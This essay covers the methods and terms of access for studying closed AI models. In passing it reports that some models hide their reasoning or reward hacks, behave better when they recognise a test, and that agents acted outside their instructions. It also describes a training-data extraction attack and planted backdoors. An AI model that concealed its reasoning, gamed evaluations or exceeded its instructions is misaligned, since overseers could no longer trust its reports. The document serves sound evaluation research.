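Researchers can't keep a copy of a closed model. The developer decides how long the model stays available, what text it adds to their prompts and which settings the API accepts. Careful experimental design can prevent some of the errors this causes and reveal others.

### Versions that change or disappear

In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would shut down Codex, its programming model. About a hundred papers had used Codex, according to *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023). After complaints, OpenAI kept the model available to researchers who applied for access.

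Notice periods are longer now. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and three for specialized variants, but previews may get only two weeks. In October 2026 it gave GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 three months' notice, half its minimum for generally available models. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice, according to its *Model deprecations*. In January 2026, Ahmed and colleagues published a study of book extraction in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced most of a Harry Potter novel. Anthropic retired the model on 19 February, so nobody can now repeat that experiment through its API.

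Until a provider retires a model, researchers can avoid silent updates by requesting a snapshot, a dated version that the provider says it will keep unchanged. Providers can point other names at a different model. OpenAI sends requests for "gpt-5.6" to GPT-5.6 Sol, and Google switched "gemini-pro-latest" to a different model in January 2026. The system that serves a snapshot can still change. For example, Anthropic's routing error in 2025 affected Claude Sonnet 4, even though its API name included a date.

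Requests to a retired Claude model fail, but Google often redirects requests for a retired Gemini model to a newer one. In October 2026 it began routing requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash, then eight weeks old, to Gemini 3.8 Flash. In September it had limited the Gemini 2.5 models to existing users but said it would serve those models until further notice. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects Google's announcements, requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash since 1 December. Gemini 4 Argon, released in October, will be replaced in the same way on 15 December. Someone who reruns an old script may get a full set of results from the wrong model without seeing an error message.

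In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists (quoted in Haggstrom, *On model weight preservation*). Anthropic also hopes to make past models available again at some point. Until it does, outsiders can't use the preserved weights to check a published result.

Researchers can protect their work by finishing each comparison within a short period and saving every raw reply, so that others can at least reanalyze the data. They can also put the same questions to an open-weight model, so that anyone can repeat that part of the study later and check whether their own setup gives the same numbers.

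### Hidden system prompts

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the system prompt and began publishing Grok's system prompts. A researcher who had collected replies at the time could easily have attributed the behavior to Grok's training.

To avoid a product's hidden system prompt, researchers can use the developer's own API, where they write the system prompt themselves, and check the token count for hidden additions. They can also repeat the main test with several system prompts. If a model refuses 30% of requests with one harmless prompt and 10% with another, neither figure describes the model in general. But studies of how a product treats its users have to use the product itself, including its hidden prompt, and their results apply only to the dates of the test.

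### Different answers at temperature zero

Identical requests often get different replies even at a temperature of zero, where a model always picks the most likely token. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab (2025) asked an open Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

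The same prompt can get different replies because of rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 again leaves 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chips add numbers. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference is enough to change the reply, so a researcher's result can depend on how busy the service is.

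Horace He rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 replies were identical. In a speed test, the rewritten version took 42 seconds instead of 26. Only the provider can make such a change to a closed model, so its users have to measure the variation. Atil and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times on eight tasks and found that accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs.

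### Sampling settings that no longer work

Users of the newest models can rarely set the temperature to zero. OpenAI restricts sampling settings on GPT-6, and its earlier reasoning models generally accepted none, according to a table that users compiled in the forum thread *Request for Compatibility Matrix*. Anthropic removed temperature, top-p and top-k for every model in the October 2026 version of its API, which returns an error if a request includes them. Older versions of the API reject non-default values only for Claude Mythos Preview and for Claude 4.7 and later models.

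Google's approach is riskier for researchers because Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore custom values for these settings, according to the *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Schmalbach points out in a blog post on the change that such a request remains valid, but the programmer loses the expected control. The marketplace OpenRouter also ignores the settings for Claude Opus 4.7. A team could therefore report a temperature of zero in good faith for an experiment that ran at the default. To check quickly, the team can set the temperature to zero and ask thirty times for a random number between 1 and 1,000. If nearly all the answers differ, the setting probably had no effect.

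Anthropic advises programmers to guide the model through the prompt instead. That is a poor substitute in an experiment, because asking for consistent answers changes the prompt being studied. For many purposes, losing control of the temperature matters little, since samples at the default setting show what ordinary users get. It matters more to researchers who want to raise the temperature to bring out rare behavior or lower it to find a model's most likely answer.

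Reasoning effort is now the main setting that users control, and its default varies between models. Google's *Gemini thinking* lists the default as high for Gemini 3.1 Pro and medium for Gemini 4 Argon, so a comparison at default settings would not show whether a difference came from the model or the effort level. According to Google's cloud documentation, a model may answer some requests without thinking even when thinking is on. Hidden reasoning also counts towards the length limit on a Gemini reply. If the model reaches the limit while still reasoning, it may return nothing, and a grader that doesn't check for empty replies would mark this as a wrong answer.

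### Hidden reasoning

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google return no readable reasoning from their newest models by default, but researchers can request a summary. Anthropic changed its default with Claude Opus 4.7, according to a programmer in the forum thread *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*. Google also returns an encrypted record of the model's reasoning. DeepSeek's API returns the reasoning in full, and researchers can also read the full reasoning of any open-weight reasoning model they run themselves.

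When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it gave three reasons for hiding the model's reasoning: user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning. OpenAI wanted to check the reasoning for signs of manipulation, so it didn't want to train the model to make it presentable, and it didn't want to show users the unpolished text. Google's experience supports avoiding such training, because accidentally penalizing a model's reasoning led the model to leave out more of its hacks. But the need for monitoring doesn't explain why vetted researchers shouldn't see the text. The competitive reason does, since rivals could use detailed reasoning to train their own models. Anthropic has said that its summaries prevent misuse, which probably includes such copying.

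Researchers can't check whether a model's reasoning matches its behavior if the API hides that reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models questions with a hint to the answer, such as a remark that a professor favored option A. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The test was possible because both models' reasoning was visible.

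When the API returns only a summary of the reasoning, the same test measures both how often the model mentions the hint and how often the summarizer keeps that mention. If the model mentions the hint in 25% of cases and the summarizer drops one mention in five, the researcher will see it in 20% and can't tell whether the model or the summarizer left it out of the others. Outsiders can still measure how often a hint changes the answer, how many reasoning tokens the model used, and how its accuracy changes with reasoning effort, but they need a model that shows its reasoning to support claims about the reasoning itself.

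### A comparison of two models

Suppose a researcher gives model A 500 questions and it gets 350 right, or 70%. If the questions are a random sample of those the researcher cares about, the standard error of the score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{500}} \approx 0.0205$$

or 2.05 percentage points. Model B gets 73% on a different set of 500 questions. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared errors, here about 2.9 points. The 95% interval for B's lead therefore runs from about −2.6 to 8.6 points, and equally good models would differ by three points or more about 30% of the time.

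Giving both models the same questions helps because they tend to find the same ones hard. Suppose the results are as follows:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 335 | 15 |
| A wrong | 30 | 120 |

The 455 questions on which the models agree say nothing about which is better. If *b* is the number that only B gets right, *c* the number that only A gets right and *n* the total, the standard error of the difference is

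$$\frac{\sqrt{b + c - (b-c)^2/n}}{n} = \frac{\sqrt{45 - 0.45}}{500} \approx 0.0133$$

B's lead is still three points, but the interval now runs from 0.4 to 5.6, which is reasonable evidence that B is better on questions of this kind. The gain in precision depends on how similar the models' errors are. If their errors were unrelated, the models would disagree on about 204 questions instead of 45, and the standard error would be 2.9 points again.

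Some of the remaining error comes from random variation in the replies. Suppose each model has a 50% chance of answering correctly on 50 of the questions and always gets the same result on the others. Averaging ten replies to each question from each model would cut the standard error of the difference from 1.3 to about 0.9 points. Doubling the number of questions would cut it by about as much with 2,000 replies instead of 10,000. New questions are therefore a better use of money if good ones are available. Repeated samples are useful when the question set is fixed or when the study is about the variation itself.

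These formulas assume that the questions are independent. Ten questions about one passage give less information than ten about different passages, because a model that misreads the passage may miss them all. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that allowing for such groups of related questions can more than triple the standard error on popular benchmarks. Alternating requests between the two models also helps, because a fault or a busy hour is then less likely to affect only one of them.

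### What to record

Zhang and colleagues recommend that papers disclose which endpoint supplied their results and verify it where possible, since a reseller may substitute another model. Other researchers would need the following to interpret or repeat a study:

- the provider, the endpoint's address and the API version
- the exact model name in the request and any model name in the reply
- the date and time of each request
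- the full prompt, including the system prompt, earlier messages and descriptions of tools
- every setting, including reasoning effort and the limit on output, and whether the API accepted it
- the number of samples per question and the rule for retrying failed requests
- all raw replies, with token counts, refusals, errors and the reason each reply ended
- the grading method and, if a model did the grading, its version and prompt

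Wan and colleagues found that developers often describe their own evaluations too briefly for outsiders to reproduce them.

### Test questions that reach the provider

Every question sent to an API reaches the provider's servers. If it later enters the training data, future models may score well by remembering it. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu et al., 2024) reviewed 255 papers and estimated that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million examples from 263 benchmarks to OpenAI's models. Many had used the ChatGPT website, where OpenAI could train on conversations. The review shows that OpenAI had access to the examples but doesn't establish that it trained on them.

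OpenAI and Anthropic say that they don't train on API requests by default, but a developer can store requests without training on them. Since 26 October 2026, Google has stored requests by default for new paid projects on one of its main interfaces, though users can turn this off. Researchers can also leave the correct answers out of their requests and hold back some questions to test later models. If a model does much better on questions its developer has already received than on equally hard new ones, it may have been trained on the earlier ones. Statistical tests for contamination rarely work on closed models, so holding back questions is a practical alternative.

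### Closed models as baselines

A baseline is an existing system that researchers compare a new one against. Rogers (2023) argued in *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines* that reviewers shouldn't require comparisons with systems that are neither open nor reasonably reproducible. If a new method loses to ChatGPT, the reason might be that ChatGPT has a better design, is a larger model, was trained on more data or had the test questions in its training set. Researchers can't tell which from the comparison, and the developer may change or retire the product before anyone repeats the test.

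One argument for studying closed models is that they have often been the best available, so a paper that leaves them out may report progress on a problem that a commercial product has already solved. Another is that millions of people use these products, so their behavior is worth studying even if little is known about their design.

The second reply is convincing, but it justifies studying closed models, not using them as baselines. Whether the first reply holds depends on what the paper claims. To show that a training method works, researchers need two models that differ only in the method, and a closed model can't provide that. To show that a system would be useful to a hospital, they should compare it with what the hospital could buy, and report the result as a measurement of a named product on a given date. Open-weight models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which anyone can keep and rerun,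 now make Rogers's standard easier to meet than it was in 2023.

### What behavior alone can't settle

Even a well-designed experiment covers only the inputs the researcher tried. If a model passes 3,000 tests without a failure, the researcher can be 95% confident that its failure rate on prompts of that kind is below 0.1%. A service with a million similar requests a day could still have up to 1,000 failures daily, and the result doesn't apply to other kinds of prompt. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can add a hidden trigger to a classifier that no feasible amount of querying would reveal. The proof rules out a general guarantee from queries alone, though it doesn't suggest that any company has added such a trigger.

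*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors who see only outputs can't examine the parts of a system separately, so they may not know whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it. This matters if somebody later removes the filter. Auditors also learn little about why a failure occurred or how to fix it. With access to the weights, they could search for failures more efficiently, examine the model's internal activity and fine-tune it to look for suppressed abilities.

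One advantage of black-box tests is that a harmful reply is direct evidence that the system can produce it, even to someone who doesn't understand the model's internals. Good behavior is harder to interpret because it has several possible explanations.

One possible explanation for a model's behavior in an experiment is that it recognized the test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) asked models to distinguish tests from real use in a set of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. Given one transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline and 50% for guessing. This shows that models can recognize tests when asked, but not that they behave differently as a result.

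Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed internal patterns associated with recognizing a test. In some cases, the model then misbehaved more often. Outsiders can make their prompts more realistic, but they can't run this experiment through an API because it requires changing the model's internal activity.

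## Who may study a closed model, and on what terms

Anyone who opens an account with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI accepts terms that limit what they can do with the company's models. Researchers who break these terms may lose their accounts before finishing a study. A few outside groups work under separate contracts, which give them much more access but let the company redact what the groups publish.

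### What the terms forbid

In early 2026, all four companies' terms for API customers banned reverse engineering and using a model's replies to train a competing model. OpenAI also banned model extraction and attempts to discover the underlying components of its systems. Google banned extracting or replicating any part of the Gemini API service, including the underlying data and parameters. Anthropic's shorter ban covered reverse engineering or duplicating its services.

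API customers may send requests automatically. The rules for chat products are stricter. OpenAI prohibited people from extracting ChatGPT's replies with a program, and Anthropic prohibited bots and scripts on Claude unless they used an API key. These rules complicate work for researchers who need to study the chat products themselves.

Researchers can usually publish what they find in a released model. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that independent testers don't need the company's approval to publish their findings on released models (*Indicator Survey Responses*, 2025). Google Cloud let customers publish benchmark results only if they included everything others would need to repeat the test and let Google test the customers' public products in return.

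### A benchmark, a size estimate and a test for memorized text

A researcher can send 500 mathematics questions to each company's API and publish the scores without violating any of the bans, because this is ordinary use. But if the questions ask for help with a cyberattack, the researcher may break the rules on harmful use, and an automatic system may close the account without anyone considering the study's purpose.

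Estimating a model's size is harder to classify. The 1,400 questions in Li's factual-recall test look like any other benchmark to the provider, but their purpose is to estimate a parameter count the company has chosen to withhold. A lawyer could argue that a parameter count is an "underlying component" of a model, or that it is only a fact about the model. Recovering a model's output table, as Carlini's team did, is much closer to extraction, and the team got OpenAI's permission before trying it. Estimates based on published prices don't require an account.

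Tests for memorized text carry the most risk, because they try to extract training data and often involve getting around safeguards. For *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever. It eventually began to output passages from its training data, and the team collected more than 10,000 of them for about $200. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. When The New York Times sued OpenAI over copied articles, OpenAI argued in court that the newspaper had used deceptive prompts that violated the company's terms, and a researcher could reasonably fear the same argument.

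### The safe harbor proposal

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked companies for two commitments. The first, a legal safe harbor, is a promise not to sue people who do safety research in good faith and follow the company's rules for disclosing flaws. The second, a technical safe harbor, is a promise not to suspend those researchers' accounts. The second matters more in practice because companies rarely sue academics but can close an account in seconds. The image generator Midjourney, for example, repeatedly banned the artist Reid Southen while he was testing whether it reproduced film stills.

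One objection is that criminals would also claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vet applicants. They also suggested that companies could give suspended users a reason and an independent appeal. Their proposal would not protect anyone who caused harm or invaded users' privacy. Companies would still face some difficult cases, because a request for malware looks the same whoever sends it. Vetting would also take time that a student with a short project may not have. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

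Companies have mostly adopted the legal half, and mainly for conventional security research. OpenAI invites hackers "acting in good faith" to report vulnerabilities and pays for some reports. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main computer crime law. In 2024 the Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI research from the ban on breaking digital locks, partly because the researchers' problems seemed to come from account bans and terms of service rather than from that law.

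The European Union's Code of Practice goes further. Companies that sign its safety chapter, as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have, agree to give suitable independent evaluators free access to their riskiest models and not to retaliate, legally or technically, for what they find and publish. Evaluators must follow the company's disclosure policy, but that policy can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. These terms are close to what Longpre and colleagues wanted, but they cover only people who assess severe risks, so someone estimating a model's size or looking for passages from novels would probably not qualify.

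### Reporting flaws that several models share

Longpre and a larger group returned to the subject in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They proposed a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, disclosure programs that accept more than security bugs, and a center that would pass each report to every company affected. The center would help because a prompt that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others, and the person who finds it may not know whom to tell. Carlini's team had to contact the affected companies individually.

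No such center handles reports for the whole industry yet. OpenAI (2025) adds some flaws in its products to the public CVE list, the standard catalog of software vulnerabilities. It adds only technical flaws that threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, software or data, which excludes a model giving dangerously bad medical advice.

### Copying a model through its outputs

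Developers have reason to watch for unusual queries. A rival can train its own model on another model's replies, which is a form of distillation, for far less than it would cost to develop the same abilities independently. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, attributing over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it identified the companies from network addresses, account details and similar evidence, but it did not publish the logs.

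Some critics replied that Anthropic had itself trained on books without their authors' permission. This may be hypocritical, but it doesn't affect whether the copying happened. Others thought 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter to DeepSeek. At 1,000 tokens each, they would come to 150 million tokens, or about 0.0005% of V4-Pro's pretraining data. But 150,000 exchanges is not a trivial number for post-training, since DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on only about 800,000 examples.

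A provider can easily mistake research for copying. Nikolić's size test takes 123,000 requests per model, nearly as many as Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek, and a full run of NightVision could take 5 billion. Copiers request long, useful answers and these tests don't, but an automatic filter that counts requests would flag both. Bans on training can also apply to researchers who want to fine-tune an open model on a closed model's replies. OpenAI made an exception for classifiers, but only if the customer kept them private, so a researcher could not release one with a paper.

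### Credits and restricted releases

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have run programs that give researchers free API credits. OpenAI's offered up to $1,000, and Anthropic's was for work on AI safety and alignment. Applicants describe their projects, the company chooses which to support, and the usual terms still apply. At Claude Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens, $1,000 buys 25 million tokens, enough to ask 500 questions five times each, at 10,000 tokens of reasoning and answer per response. The same $1,000 would cover less than a twentieth of the cost of a NightVision run on GPT-6 Luna.

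Credits don't help researchers study models they aren't allowed to use. Most academics can't get access to Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, so they can't check how it differs from Fable 5.2. Outsiders can't test a model that a company uses only internally unless the company invites them to.

### Access between an API and the weights

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) asked what kinds of access researchers need. They recommended a research API that would show approved users more than customers see, along with basic facts about the model, while the weights stayed on the developer's servers. The table lists the kinds of access, roughly from least to most.

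| Access | Examples of questions it lets researchers answer |
|---|---|
| Text replies | How does the model behave, and which facts and passages can it recall? |
| Log-probabilities, including for text the researcher supplies | What is the hidden dimension? Was a benchmark in the training data? |
| Full reasoning | Does the model mention the hint that changed its answer? |
| Fine-tuning | Can further training remove safeguards or bring out suppressed abilities? |
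| Earlier versions from training, and related models of other sizes | Which stage of training produced a behavior? Does it grow with size? |
| Internal activity, with the ability to change it | Does the model behave well only because it recognizes a test? |
| Weights | How many parameters and layers are there? Can others repeat the experiment years later? |

Developers lose some secrecy at each step, which is a reason to vet researchers and limit how much they can download, but not to restrict everyone to the access a paying customer has. A developer could also answer the questions about size by publishing the basic facts, without giving anyone access to the model.

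### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside testers with more than ordinary access needed the company's consent to publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from the company's contracts, which required testers to submit their work for written approval. The contracts treated their own terms and all outputs of unreleased models as confidential. As late as October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published a review of an Anthropic risk report under terms that let Anthropic veto the entire review. Anthropic made no redactions, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

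In September 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents acted outside their instructions, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like" access. Six METR staff now have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk teams. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that evaluators can report on evidence the company won't publish itself, and gives "compute or training information" as examples of commercially sensitive material.

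OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the four organizations the company chose in November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the scope of each agreement.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No veto, but Anthropic can redact certain categories of information |
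| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI can redact confidential information; findings from staff conversations need its confirmation or independent evidence |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | OpenAI can redact non-public information; nothing about internal-only models |
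| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal activity of models during training | OpenAI can redact confidential information; the main readers are OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, and says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether they get anything beyond the agreed material.

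Critics told NPR that OpenAI had not kept its promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, noted that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She thought interviews were important because employees can point out what evaluators are missing. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The criticism and the reply can both be true, but an evaluator who sees only what was agreed in advance is much less likely to find a problem that nobody at the company thought to mention.

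Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its first assessment there but received free tokens, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI said in 2025 that it offers to pay all its testers, regardless of the result, and that some decline. Free access still creates some dependence, since a company can choose not to invite a harsh critic back.

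OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication. Its September principles for assessors include time to fix problems before they become public, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay is reasonable for a flaw that attackers could exploit. It is harder to justify when the finding is that a company's tests are weak, because such a finding gives attackers little to use.

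The new agreements improve on the 2025 contracts in one respect, by letting the evaluators describe the conditions they worked under. Apollo can report when OpenAI refuses to confirm something staff said. Transluce will list its requests for access and identify the ones OpenAI declined. Its unredacted report will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's first report from inside Anthropic, shows how this works for training details. Over eleven weeks, METR staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, headcount and training compute. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. But Anthropic redacted most of the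 evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

For that report, Anthropic could redact anything non-public. The categories it announced in October are narrower but include information about model architectures, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Transluce's agreement with OpenAI covers intellectual property, which would probably include a parameter count. Evaluators may therefore learn a model's size or training compute, but they can't publish it if the company objects. They can only tell readers that something is missing and whether the omission affected their conclusions.
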